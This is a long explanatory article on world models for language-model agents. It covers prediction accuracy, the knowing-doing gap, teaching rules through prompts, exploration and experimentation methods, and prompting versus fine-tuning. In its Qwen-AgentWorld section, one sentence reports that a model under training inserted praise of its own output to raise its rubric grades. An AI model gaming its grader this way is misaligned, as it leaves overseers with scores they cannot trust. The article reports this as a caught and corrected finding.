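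Li and colleagues then tested whether actions planned with the fine-tuned model would work in the real environment. An agent played a whole task with the model standing in for the environment, and the researchers replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate when it played in the real environment from the start. Averaged over seven agents, the ratio for the Qwen model was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. In WebShop, the agents succeeded on about 30% of tasks when they played in the real environment and about 20% when they planned with the model. Because the ratio compares overall success rates, it can exceed 1, and it doesn't show that the same tasks succeeded both times.

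Weak agents did worse by this measure, probably because they took actions that were rare in the training trajectories from GPT-4o. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.49 to 0.81 when the training trajectories came from four agents instead of GPT-4o alone.

An imperfect world model can still be useful for a single important decision. In WebShop, checking out ends the task, so the researchers let agents simulate the checkout first and keep shopping if the world model predicted failure. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by one to four percentage points, depending on how many checks it was allowed.

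### What the comparison leaves open

The gap between prompted and fine-tuned models looks very large, and the 2026 survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* calls it one of the field's most consistent findings. But *From Word to World* probably overstates how much of the gap comes from a lack of knowledge.

One reason is the scoring. Without examples, GPT-5 got 35% on ALFWorld and 13% on SciWorld, while GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, got 45% and 41%. GPT-5 probably didn't know less about kitchens or thermometers. Three examples added 32 points to its ALFWorld score and 36 to its SciWorld score, as one would expect if it had mostly been describing the right events in the wrong words. A fine-tuned model has seen the environment's wording thousands of times. Li and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching understates accuracy in TextWorld, where several wordings can describe one state, and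 for StableToolBench they also report the overlap in words. The gap is still wide on that measure, with 79% for the fine-tuned Qwen model and at most 14% for any prompted one. Part of this gap must come from missing knowledge, since a model can't guess what an unfamiliar tool's database contains.

The prompted models also had much less information to learn from. They were given three examples, while the fine-tuned models were trained on tens of thousands of trajectories. The results show that three examples are a poor substitute for a large training set, but they can't show what a good prompt would have achieved, because no prompt included the rules or relevant retrieved logs.

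The world model got its near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld when it had a full description of the starting state, including what was in every closed cupboard. An agent doing a task rarely has such a description, so the 99.9% score measures how well the model knows the rules when it is given the hidden facts.

Finally, the prompted models date from 2024 and 2025, although Li and colleagues presented the work in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics. No one appears to have published results from the same test with 2026 models. The closest alternative is Qwen-AgentWorld, whose benchmark has 2,170 questions from real sessions in seven domains, including command-line terminals, software repositories, web search and Android phones. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real observation and grades it on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and consistency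 with earlier steps. The average grade out of 100 was 58.3 for GPT-5.4, 57.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.6 for Claude Opus 4.8. The Qwen team's model, trained on a large collection of such sessions, got 58.7.

These grades are rubric scores, not percentages of correct answers, so they can't be compared with the exact-match scores. The best prompted models scored almost the same as one trained specially to predict environments. Still, training raised the larger Qwen model's grade from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller one's from 47.7 to 56.4. Some of that gain may come from learning to suit the grading, because the training rewarded the model with the same five-part rubric, and the team caught it inserting praise of its own output to raise its grades. The team took steps to stop this, and separate checks with fixed rules supported the main results.

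The two studies may have measured different benefits. Li and colleagues trained and tested a model in the same environment, so it could learn that environment's rules and phrases. The Qwen team drew its training and test data from separate sources, so its model had to rely on general knowledge of how terminals or phones behave, which frontier models already have. If so, the case for training is strongest for details specific to one installation, such as the warehouse's requeue rule. Developers can also write down those details most easily.

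The models got their lowest grades on web search, with none above 38. Search results depend on what is on the web that day, which a model can't work out from the rules alone, whether it is prompted or trained, so an agent that needs the results should run the search.

### Small errors over many steps

The further ahead an agent plans without observing its environment, the more accurate each prediction has to be. If each step is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, all $k$ steps are right with probability $p^k$. For ten steps on ALFWorld, that probability is $0.77^{10} \approx 0.07$ at Claude Sonnet 4.5's 77% accuracy and $0.9987^{10} \approx 0.99$ at the fine-tuned model's 99.87%. To have a 90% chance of getting ten steps in a row right, a model needs about 99% accuracy on each one.

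The formula is only a rough guide. Errors often come from a single rule that the model gets wrong, so they cluster in the chains that involve that rule. An early error can also cause later ones, because the wrong prediction becomes part of the history the model uses for its next prediction. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of language-based world models falls substantially as the predicted sequences get longer.

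Many errors are harmless, though. The fine-tuned model's predictions on TextWorld matched exactly 70.6% of the time. At that rate, the chance of ten exact matches in a row is only about 3%, yet plans made in its simulated TextWorld succeeded 92% as often as play in the real one. Most of the mismatches must have been in wording or in details that the plans didn't depend on. A developer should therefore count only errors in facts that would change the next action, and use that rate in the formula.

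Errors build up much less when an agent sees the real result after every action. At 77% accuracy, it will still mispredict about two steps in ten, but each new prediction starts from what really happened. Seeing real results only occasionally can also help a lot. In WebShop, the plans GPT-4o made using the fine-tuned model's simulation of the site succeeded only 56% as often as when it acted on the real site. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the figure rose to nearly 100%.

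Checking the result afterwards doesn't help when an action can't be undone. The warehouse agent can check the order at 11:05 and see that it is back in the queue, but by then the parcel may have missed its van. Predictions matter most for actions like this, but a bad prediction can be worse than none. In Ashok and colleagues' experiments, an agent proposed up to five actions, predicted the result of each, and took the one whose predicted result it rated highest. On the shopping site, Gemma 4 31B earned 90% of the reward it would have had with perfect predictions when it acted without predicting, 60% when it relied on its own predictions without fine-tuning, and 94% when it used a fine-tuned world model.

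### Right predictions, wrong actions

A model can also pass the prediction test and still act badly, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with a game in which the player chooses one of several buttons to press on each of 50 turns. Each button has its own average reward, so the player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying the others. A standard method called UCB scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus for having been tried rarely, and picks the button with the highest score.

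The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024, to write out the method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When its calculation was right, it still pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time, and the button its calculation favoured only 21% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, but the pattern is the same.

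Making the model try every button once at the start improved its performance greatly, nearly to the level of UCB. Reinforcement learning also made smaller Gemma models explore more, though still too little.

Later results suggest that the gap depends heavily on whether the model reasons before it acts. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgements about whether a task needs an outside tool with whether they then called one. For the standard version of Qwen3-235B, a right judgement followed by a wrong action was 42.6 percentage points more common than a wrong judgement followed by a right action. For the version trained to reason at length, the difference was 2.0 points. Small models still often fail to act on correct reasoning. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the button test with Qwen2.5-7B, which turned correct reasoning into the correct action 41.6% of the time, and 50.3% after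 training as an agent that reads scientific papers.

Newer models still show this gap. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) studied cancer treatment decisions and found that in 3.1–9.1% of cases, the models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but didn't choose it. Some of these cases may be ordinary indecision, since a model can mention a step while listing the options without endorsing it. The most cautious models had the largest gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest, but mainly because it committed to a treatment more readily, often the wrong one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds a gap in strategic games too, including when the model has already written down its estimate of the hidden information.

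Some apparent failures to act may really be failures to predict. In one run of Deb and Krishnan's stock-ordering simulation, Claude Sonnet 5 recognized in week 16 that the port was congested and skipped its next sea order. By week 22 its shelves had been empty for two weeks, but it still ordered nothing, on the grounds that 104 units were on their way. Those units were stuck behind the same congestion, and the model doesn't seem to have worked out what that meant for its next delivery. GPT-5.4's lapses look more like failures to act on information it had. It mentioned spikes in freight prices in its notes, but in 87% of the scenarios with a spike, it never used the option to lock in a rate.

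Prediction scores alone can be a poor guide to how well an agent will act. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* compared models trained on correct next observations with models trained on mismatched ones. In the household environment, the mismatched training lowered prediction accuracy by 29.8% but first-attempt success by only 2.75%.

For the warehouse, the developer can reuse the 50 requeue cases with the rule in the prompt. The agent receives the customer's request and chooses what to do, in a separate session so that the prediction question doesn't serve as a hint. Suppose the agent predicted the requeue in 46 cases but warned the customer or asked staff to hold the parcel in only 28 of those. In the other 18, it failed to use its prediction. The developer can then have the agent write down its prediction before every edit and run the cases again. If the count rises from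 28 to 44, the harness can require that step. If the count barely changes, the agent may need training on the outcomes of its own actions.

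## Teaching the rules through the prompt

When a prediction test shows that a model doesn't know a rule but could apply it, the developer can try to teach it the rule in the prompt. If somebody already knows the rule, a sentence is enough to state it. Otherwise, the model has to find the rule in logs, in its own past attempts or by experiment. Each of these takes more work to set up than the one before.

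### Stating the rules

The warehouse prompt could state the requeue rule. But if the prompt contains many rules, the model may more often miss when a rule applies.

*CL-bench*, mentioned earlier for its invented legal systems, measures how well models do this. Experts wrote 500 contexts, such as the rules of a made-up game or the manual for a new product, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Without the contexts, one model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models from late 2025 solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

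An answer passes only if it meets every criterion on a checklist, and checklists average 16.6 criteria. If a model met each criterion independently with probability 0.9, it would pass only about 17% of the time, since $0.9^{16.6} \approx 0.17$. Many failed answers may therefore have been mostly right, though one missing step can still ruin a procedure. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to write commands for a delivery drone using the drone's manual. It correctly refused to use an override function that the manual didn't list, but it left out the documented request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination.

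The missing information was nearly always in the prompt. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the benchmark's specification items, the individual requirements on an answer, to something in the task or its context. About 72% were stated outright. Twelve existing methods for making better use of the context gave only limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt. In *CL-bench*'s own count of errors, more than half of each model's failures involved ignoring part of the context, and at least 60% involved misapplying it. (One answer can do both.)

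The form of the rules also seems to matter. When the context set out regulations like a reference manual, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Models did much worse when they had to advise on a complicated case using legal principles. They did worst, at 11.8% on average, when they had to infer a law from data or reason inside a simulated environment. So it is probably better to give the warehouse agent each rule as a condition and an effect than to give it a page about how the packing team works.

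### Looking the rules up

A real system may have hundreds of pages of documentation, and putting all of it in the prompt costs money and reduces accuracy. In *CL-bench*, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was more than 20 percentage points lower on inputs above 120,000 tokens than on inputs of up to 15,000. All five models in the comparison did worse on longer inputs, though some of the decline may be because longer contexts come with harder tasks.

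With retrieval, the harness searches the documentation and adds only the passages that look relevant. This needs accurate documentation and a search that finds the right page. In the warehouse, a search for "change delivery address" will find the page on editing orders but could miss a page on batch jobs that explains what happens next. The agent can run more searches as it works, but it has to suspect there is something to find. If nobody has documented the rule, searching won't help.

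An agent can have a complete rulebook and still not know how to act well. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. The prompt contains a compressed version of the rules, and the model can open the full rulebook or look up any card. Each model plays ten games, takes notes, and is scored on the better of its last two. At launch, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little evidence of learning. The models had the rules but lacked a good sense of which combinations of cards and routes worked well.

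### Showing transitions and worked cases

If nobody has written down the rule, the developer can put logged transitions in the prompt. These transitions have to be relevant, as the earlier comparison of random and retrieved logs showed. Even then, a model can extract the right information from its prompt and fail to use it.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure with a puzzle adapted from Lepori and colleagues. In one version, 16 fruits are arranged in a four-by-four grid that the model never sees. The model sees only a list of the 48 to 80 fruits visited on a walk across the grid, each next to the one before it. The prompt then gives some pairs, such as lime and fig, where the second fruit is two places to the right of the first, and the model has to complete a new pair.

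The researchers tested whether a model had worked out the layout by training a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activations to predict which fruits are neighbours. The probe did far better than chance, so the activations contained something like a map of the grid. But the models did poorly on the puzzle without further help.

The researchers then added up to 32 worked cases to the prompt. Each had its own arrangement of fruits, a walk, the example pairs and the correct answer. Accuracy rose in all three Qwen3 models and all five grid shapes in the main experiment, and models from other families improved too. The model couldn't have learned where the fruits were in the new grid from the worked cases, because their arrangements were different. The probe also found the map about equally well with and without the worked cases.

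The models used the map more when the prompt included worked cases. Erasing the map from the activations hurt predictions more than erasing an unrelated part of the same size, and this difference was larger with worked cases than without them. The models' attention also shifted from the instruction towards the walk. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that the map doesn't explain all of the improvement, because worked cases can also teach shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely answers. Their grid also never changes, so the experiment doesn't test whether models learn the effects of actions from worked cases.

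They did find gains on more practical tasks. Worked examples from other websites improved models' choice of the next action on an unfamiliar site, and examples from other Othello games led to more legal moves. They also report gains on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of visual puzzles, but these are weaker evidence because the measure was the share of correct cells in the answer, and copying the input gets 51% and 57% of the cells right.

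For the warehouse, this suggests an easy step to try if an agent has relevant logs and still predicts badly. The developer can add a solved case from another site to the prompt, with that site's logs, a question about one of its orders and the correct answer. The other site may have different rules, because the case is there to show the agent how to use logs to answer such a question.

### Replaying past attempts

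An agent that works in one environment for weeks produces its own logs. The simplest way to use them is to keep the whole history in the prompt. The harness can also retrieve selected episodes, or the agent can keep notes.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared these options. The benchmark is also abbreviated to CL-Bench, but unlike in the other CL-Bench, agents aren't told the rules and have to discover them over a sequence of related tasks. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, where electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

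To separate learning from general ability, the researchers also ran each system with its memory wiped before every question. If $\bar r_{\text{memory}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{wiped}}$ are the average scores with and without memory, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, the normalized gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{wiped}}}.$$

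Gain measures how much of the possible improvement a system achieves with memory. A system that scores 0.4 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of 1, has a gain of 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt had the best result, an average gain of 25.4% over six kinds of task. When the same model kept a notepad, its gain was 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost more than any other system.

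Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems, but the evidence for this is mixed. With GPT-5.4, a retrieval system called Mem0 gained 20.2% and plain history 20.1%, with wide margins of error. Mem0 leads by more on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, at 22.4% to 18.9%. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, none of which uses a current frontier model or updates its weights.

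Past attempts stop helping when the agent draws the wrong lesson from them. Agents on the database task often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. In a task of estimating patient survival from a series of medical studies, misleading correlations seem to have kept every system from learning the shared structure. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that agents with logs of past attempts may skip checks they would otherwise make.

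Newer models learn better from their attempts. For the board game, Epoch AI measures learning as the difference between a model's score with eight practice games and its score with none. Around July 2026, this difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the game's 21 objectives with practice than without it in one configuration, and other frontier models completed two or three more. An outside audit of the July version found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded many anecdotes instead of the long-term strategy they needed.

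Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, so the model had learned something real about the game. Epoch AI still banned the card because it let players avoid much of the strategy the test was meant to measure.

### Exploring before the work starts

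The methods so far use whatever the agent happens to encounter. An agent can also explore an environment before any customer gives it a task. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, call their version of this dynamics grounding. (Their paper originally had the title *Grounded Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents*.) On websites, it works as follows:

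1. A language model reads a short description of the site and invents ten personas with something to find out. On a travel site, one might be a first-time visitor who wants to see what happens when she searches for a flight without choosing a date.
2. For each persona, an agent explores the site for up to 30 steps. After every action, a model summarizes the old page, the action and the new page as a rule, such as "clicking Go opens a calendar". The agent sees the rules collected so far, which encourages it to try something new.
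3. A reasoning model removes rules that are trivial or repeated.
4. The harness adds the remaining rules to the agent's prompt for every later task on that site.

Nobody has to supply example solutions, and the weights stay fixed. The researchers tested the method on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites with 812 tasks. These are the success rates for GPT-4.1:

| Site | Tasks | Without rules | With rules |
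|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 187 | 37% | 33% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31% | 27% |
| GitLab (code hosting) | 180 | 48% | 45% |
| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% |
| Reddit (forum) | 106 | 29% | 42% |
| Several sites at once | 48 | 2% | 23% |

The last row is the paper's headline result, but it amounts to about ten more tasks solved out of 48. On the three largest sites, the rules made the agent slightly worse. Chen and colleagues report that overall success rose from 30% to 35%. However, weighting the table's rates by the number of tasks gives about 34% without rules and 35% with them, so the overall benefit for GPT-4.1 may have been very small. The researchers suggest that ordinary shopping sites behave as the model already expects, so the extra text mostly hinders the agent.

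The results for a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, are more convincing. Its overall success rate rose from 12% to 18%, with gains on every site and no change on the multi-site tasks. With a separate world model fine-tuned to predict the next page, it reached only 13.5%. That world model needed training data from 870 tasks, and simulation took about 140 seconds per step. The prompted version explored each site once, using about 7 million tokens per site. GPT-4o mini did as well when it explored for itself as when GPT-4.1 explored for it.

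GPT-4.1 improved from 55.5% to 64% on a test of function calling, where the agent works with programming interfaces. Without the filtering step, it reached 61%.

Dynamics grounding would struggle with the warehouse rule because it derives each rule from a single step. When the explorer edits a picked order, the reply is "success". If the explorer looks the order up after 11:00 and finds it back in the queue, the latest step seems to show that looking up an order sends it back. To find the real cause, the explorer would have to compare edited and unedited orders over time. It would also need a test copy of the system, since exploring a live one could delay real parcels.

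### A separate remedy for unfamiliar formats

An agent may also fail for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as trying to click "Search" on a site where the button says "Go". To address this, Chen and colleagues use syntactic alignment, which makes the model more likely to use the words that appear in its current environment.

Just before a language model chooses a token, it has a vector $H$ for each position in the text, which it multiplies by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Syntactic alignment adds one small vector $\delta$ to all of these:

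$$\text{scores} = (H + \delta)W^{T} = HW^{T} + \delta W^{T}.$$

At each turn, one training step adjusts the vector $\delta$ so that the model better predicts the text already in its prompt. The vector resets to zero at the start of each episode.

The second term, $\delta W^{T}$, is the same at every position. It can make "Go" more likely and "Search" less likely everywhere, but it can't express a rule such as "clicking Go opens a calendar if no date is selected", so the method suits formats but not dynamics. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so developers can't use it with a closed model through an API.

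The gains were small, and delay per step rose by only about 3%. For Qwen2.5-14B, success rose from 17% to 18% on WebArena and from 21.6% to 25.2% on simulated airline customer service. Combining both methods raised WebArena success to 21%, but on function calling the combination did slightly worse than dynamics grounding alone.

### Running experiments

An agent may need to choose its tests deliberately to learn a rule with an exact threshold. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called HExA that does this without changing any weights. The paper tests HExA mainly on Interphyre, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent chooses the position and size of a red ball so that the resulting collisions achieve a goal. It can inspect the scene, run part or all of a simulation, and see which objects touched.

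HExA has three parts. The actor is a language model that works on a puzzle for up to 25 turns, forming a guess, testing it and adjusting. After a batch of puzzles, a second model, the evolver, compares the successful attempts with the failed ones and records reusable skills and common mistakes in a skill bank. Each skill states a principle and when to apply it, and has a score based on how well the attempts behind it went. Each mistake is listed with a likely cause and a correction. A retriever then adds the highest-scoring entries to the actor's prompt for the next batch, so earlier lessons affect which experiments the actor tries. The bank has a size limit, so the evolver has to merge or drop entries. For the final test, the researchers froze the bank and used new puzzle layouts.

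In the catapult level, the red ball has to land on one end of an arm to throw a green ball to a target. According to the bank for this level, the agent should drop the red ball at a horizontal position of about 0.3, and a height of −0.5 gives the longest throw. Changing the height by 0.25 usually moves the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units, but at some heights a tiny change has a huge effect on the throw. If that happens, the agent should try the midpoint between its last two heights instead of making more small adjustments.

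In one test layout, the target was at 3.50. The agent started at the recommended height of −0.5, and the green ball landed too far away, at 4.78. At a height of 0, the ball landed at −0.92, behind the catapult. The agent took such a large change as a sign that it was in one of the unstable regions, so it tried the midpoint, −0.25. The ball landed at 3.29, within the bank's recommended margin for committing to a placement, and the attempt succeeded.

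Any frontier model can predict that a weight falling on one end of a lever will throw up the other end. But the models lacked the specific numbers for this catapult and a warning about where small changes start to have large effects, neither of which general physics would have supplied.

These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on new catapult layouts:

| Method | Solved | Tokens of past experience in the prompt |
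|---|---|---|
| Answering without experiments | 0% | none |
| Experimenting on each puzzle afresh | 11% | none |
| Retrieving past attempts by usefulness (MemRL) | 49% | 10,100 |
| Retrieving similar past attempts | 62.9% | 6,500 |
| HExA | 82.7% | 2,400 |

On the other very hard level, Pass the Parcel, Sonnet scored 0% without experiments, 20% with them, and 96% with HExA. GPT-6 Astra scored 6% and 0% on the two levels without help. With HExA, it solved 100% of the layouts on one level and 76% on the other.

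With the skill bank but no chance to experiment, Sonnet solved 19% of layouts on average over the two levels, or 45% with extended reasoning. It solved 90% when it could also try placements and learn only whether each had worked, and 91% when it received full simulation details. So most of the benefit came from knowing roughly where to start and then having several tries. The need for several tries is a serious limit in many real environments. The warehouse agent can't release the same parcel 25 times to see when it reaches the van in time, unless it has a realistic test system.

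Chandra and colleagues also tested transfer. They gave the evolver skill banks from three easier levels and a description of the catapult level, but no attempts at it. The evolver kept general principles, such as how drop height affects an impact, and removed the old coordinates. With the resulting bank, Sonnet solved 44% of catapult layouts, compared with 11% without it. The gap between 44% and 82.7% suggests how much depended on practice with the catapult itself.

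HExA also improved models on word problems, logic puzzles, games and the discovery of physical laws. It beat the other memory methods in nine of ten comparisons. In a small comparison with training, Qwen2.5-3B learned two easier levels through either HExA or GRPO. With the same number of interactions, HExA reached 23.3% and 12% on the two levels, while GRPO reached 20% and 6%. GRPO needed 3.2 times as many interactions to catch up on one level and 1.5 times as many on the other. A 3-billion-parameter model isn't much of a guide to frontier models, but the result fits the general expectation that prompting makes faster use of a small amount of experience than training does.

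The success of these short written lessons seems to conflict with the results from *Continual Learning Bench*, where notes and playbooks did worse than full history. Two differences may explain this. The catapult works similarly in every layout, so a good lesson stays useful, while the database changes halfway through. HExA's evolver compares many successes and failures before it writes a lesson, and uses scores to decide what to keep. An agent taking notes during a single sequence has less evidence and may record a mistake as a rule.

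### Newer weights or a better setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player must discover by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in March that humans could solve all the games, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

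The two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra differ by about 30 points, and this difference comes from the setup because the model is the same. The rise from under 1% to 70.3% on the standard setup comes from newer models. These figures don't establish that the setup always matters less than the model, because they don't include an early-2026 model in the adapted setup. A weak model might gain either nothing or a great deal from that setup.

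In both months, the models had to work out what each game's controls did while playing, with that experience in the prompt, so the newer weights also don't necessarily contain the games' rules. Later training probably made the models better at exploring and drawing conclusions, and practice on similar games may have helped. If a model fails to learn an environment from context, the next model may therefore succeed without fine-tuning on that environment. A failure in one harness is also weak evidence that the model needs new weights.

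### How much to put in the prompt

Any such harness has a setting for how much history to keep before replacing it with a summary, a step known as compaction. Epoch AI tried two settings in the board game, summarizing either at 250,000 tokens or later, when the context window was about 90% full. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the earlier summary, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The remaining three models, two of them also from Anthropic, did slightly better with the earlier summary.

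A skill bank's relevance matters at least as much as its length. On one Interphyre level, Sonnet solved 50% of layouts with that level's skill bank, 9.3% with a bank of similar length from another level, and 12% with an empty bank. On a different level, removing the two highest-scoring skills lowered success from 76.7% to 65.3%, while removing the two lowest-scoring ones made no difference.

A developer can run the same check on a warehouse prompt by removing one group of rules at a time and repeating the prediction test. If some rules make no difference on either ordinary or rare cases, the developer can delete them or move them to documentation that the agent looks up when needed. As in the earlier test, the developer has to deliberately include enough rare cases.

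## Learning the same text in the prompt or in the weights

One way to choose between prompting and training is to put a text in a model's prompt, train a separate copy of the model on the same text, and compare their answers. A fair comparison requires using the same model and data, and making a similar effort to find a good prompt as to find a good learning rate and number of training passes. The test also needs both questions that resemble the training examples and questions that don't, because the two methods can perform equally well on one kind and very differently on the other.

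By 2023, several studies had concluded that language models handle unfamiliar inputs better when prompted than when fine-tuned. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that most of these studies had prompted very large models, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and fine-tuned much smaller ones, such as RoBERTa-large with 350 million. It compared the two methods on the same seven OPT models, with up to 30 billion parameters, and gave each method 16 examples. The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the unfamiliar test pairs were designed to fool a model that relies on shared words. Fine-tuning did about as well as prompting on ordinary pairs and often better on the unfamiliar ones.

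The result on tricky pairs partly depended on which saved version of the model the researchers tested. When they chose the version that scored best on ordinary pairs, only the largest models did well on tricky ones. Smaller models also did well when the researchers used scores on tricky pairs to choose the version, and 50 such pairs were enough to find a good one.

Too little fine-tuning can also bias a comparison. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) note that one study favouring prompting used only a single pass through the data for fine-tuning. In their own experiments, the best number of passes was typically 7 or 8 for Llama-2 models and 37 for Llama-3 models.

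### Invented facts

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two routes on facts that couldn't have been in pretraining. For their largest dataset, they took 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a made-up word. They then wrote the facts up as 2,200 short articles. The model might read that gruds are a type of abmes (dogs are mammals) and that abmes are rony (warm-blooded). The tests covered four kinds of question:

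- rephrasings of facts in the training text
- reversals, such as "abmes include gruds"
- syllogisms, such as "gruds are rony"
- category inheritance, where the text gives only a category's parent and the model has to infer everything else about it

They also used three simpler datasets: descriptions of fictional celebrities, 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and 69 syllogisms.

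The researchers mainly used Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned it on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, then checked which of several possible answers it assigned the highest probability. For the largest datasets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model performed worse with longer prompts. They fine-tuned a third version on the original text plus inferences that a language model had drawn from it.

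| Test | Text in the prompt | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | near perfect | near zero | near perfect |
| Made-up comparisons, reversed | somewhat better than fine-tuning | weaker | best |
| Simple syllogisms | much better than fine-tuning | above chance | best overall |
| Animals and objects, reversals and syllogisms | better than fine-tuning | above chance on reversals | often better than the prompt |
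| Animals and objects, category inheritance | barely better than fine-tuning | poor | still poor |

Fine-tuning did generalize to some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that eagles are a type of bird. A model can also get some syllogisms right by word association, without following the logic. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning even beat prompting on some tests, including syllogisms. All these models date from 2024 and answered without a reasoning phase. A current model that can reason about the text in its prompt would probably do better, perhaps even on category inheritance.

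### Why reversal is easy in a prompt

The celebrity dataset comes from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". One sentence in the dataset is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". If this sentence is in the prompt and a user asks who directed the film, the model can match the title in the question to the title in the sentence and then pick out the name beside it. The order of the name and the title matters little, because both are in the prompt.

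Fine-tuning on the sentence teaches the model to predict the film after reading the name, so it raises $P(\text{film} \mid \text{name})$. The question needs $P(\text{name} \mid \text{film})$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{film}) = \frac{P(\text{film} \mid \text{name})\,P(\text{name})}{P(\text{film})}.$$

A perfectly consistent reasoner who learned one of these probabilities would therefore normally update the other. But a network computes each probability from its weights, not from the other probability, and training on this sentence adjusts the weights that lead from the name to the film.

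*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified model whose weights work like a table, with a column for each cue and a row for each answer. Training fills the cell in the "Daphne" column and the "film" row. The reversed question uses the cell in the "film" column and the "Daphne" row, which stays at zero, so Daphne scores no higher than anyone else. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund and colleagues likewise found that the right name was no more likely than a random word. Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it chose other celebrities whose names had come at the end of their training sentences, regardless of the question.

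The reversal curse depends on how the model is trained. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, largely solved it by also training on each text in reverse word order, while keeping names intact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) finds that when models learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, a training step in one direction also tends to help in the other.

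Environment logs also have a direction, because actions come before their effects. A model fine-tuned on the warehouse's logs might learn that an edited order returns to the queue. If a manager then asks why an order is back in the queue, and the prompt doesn't mention the edit, the model may not suggest an edit as the cause.

### Adding inferences to the training data

Lampinen and colleagues' remedy uses the model's ability to draw inferences from text in its prompt to improve its training data. In the local version, a language model rewrites each sentence separately, including in reverse. In the global version, it gets the whole training set plus one document and writes out what follows from them. The researchers then fine-tune on the original text and these additions, which state conclusions the original only implied but contain no new information.

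Splitting the expanded articles into separate sentences also helped. If an article states a fact and then rephrases it, the model can predict the second version from the first, so it learns little from the repetition. *New News* (2025) reports a similar effect, "contextual shadowing", in which models learned invented news less well when the news itself came before the rephrasings or questions they trained on. Like Lampinen and colleagues, it found that plain fine-tuning did much worse than prompting, and that training on questions and answers written by the model itself narrowed the gap.

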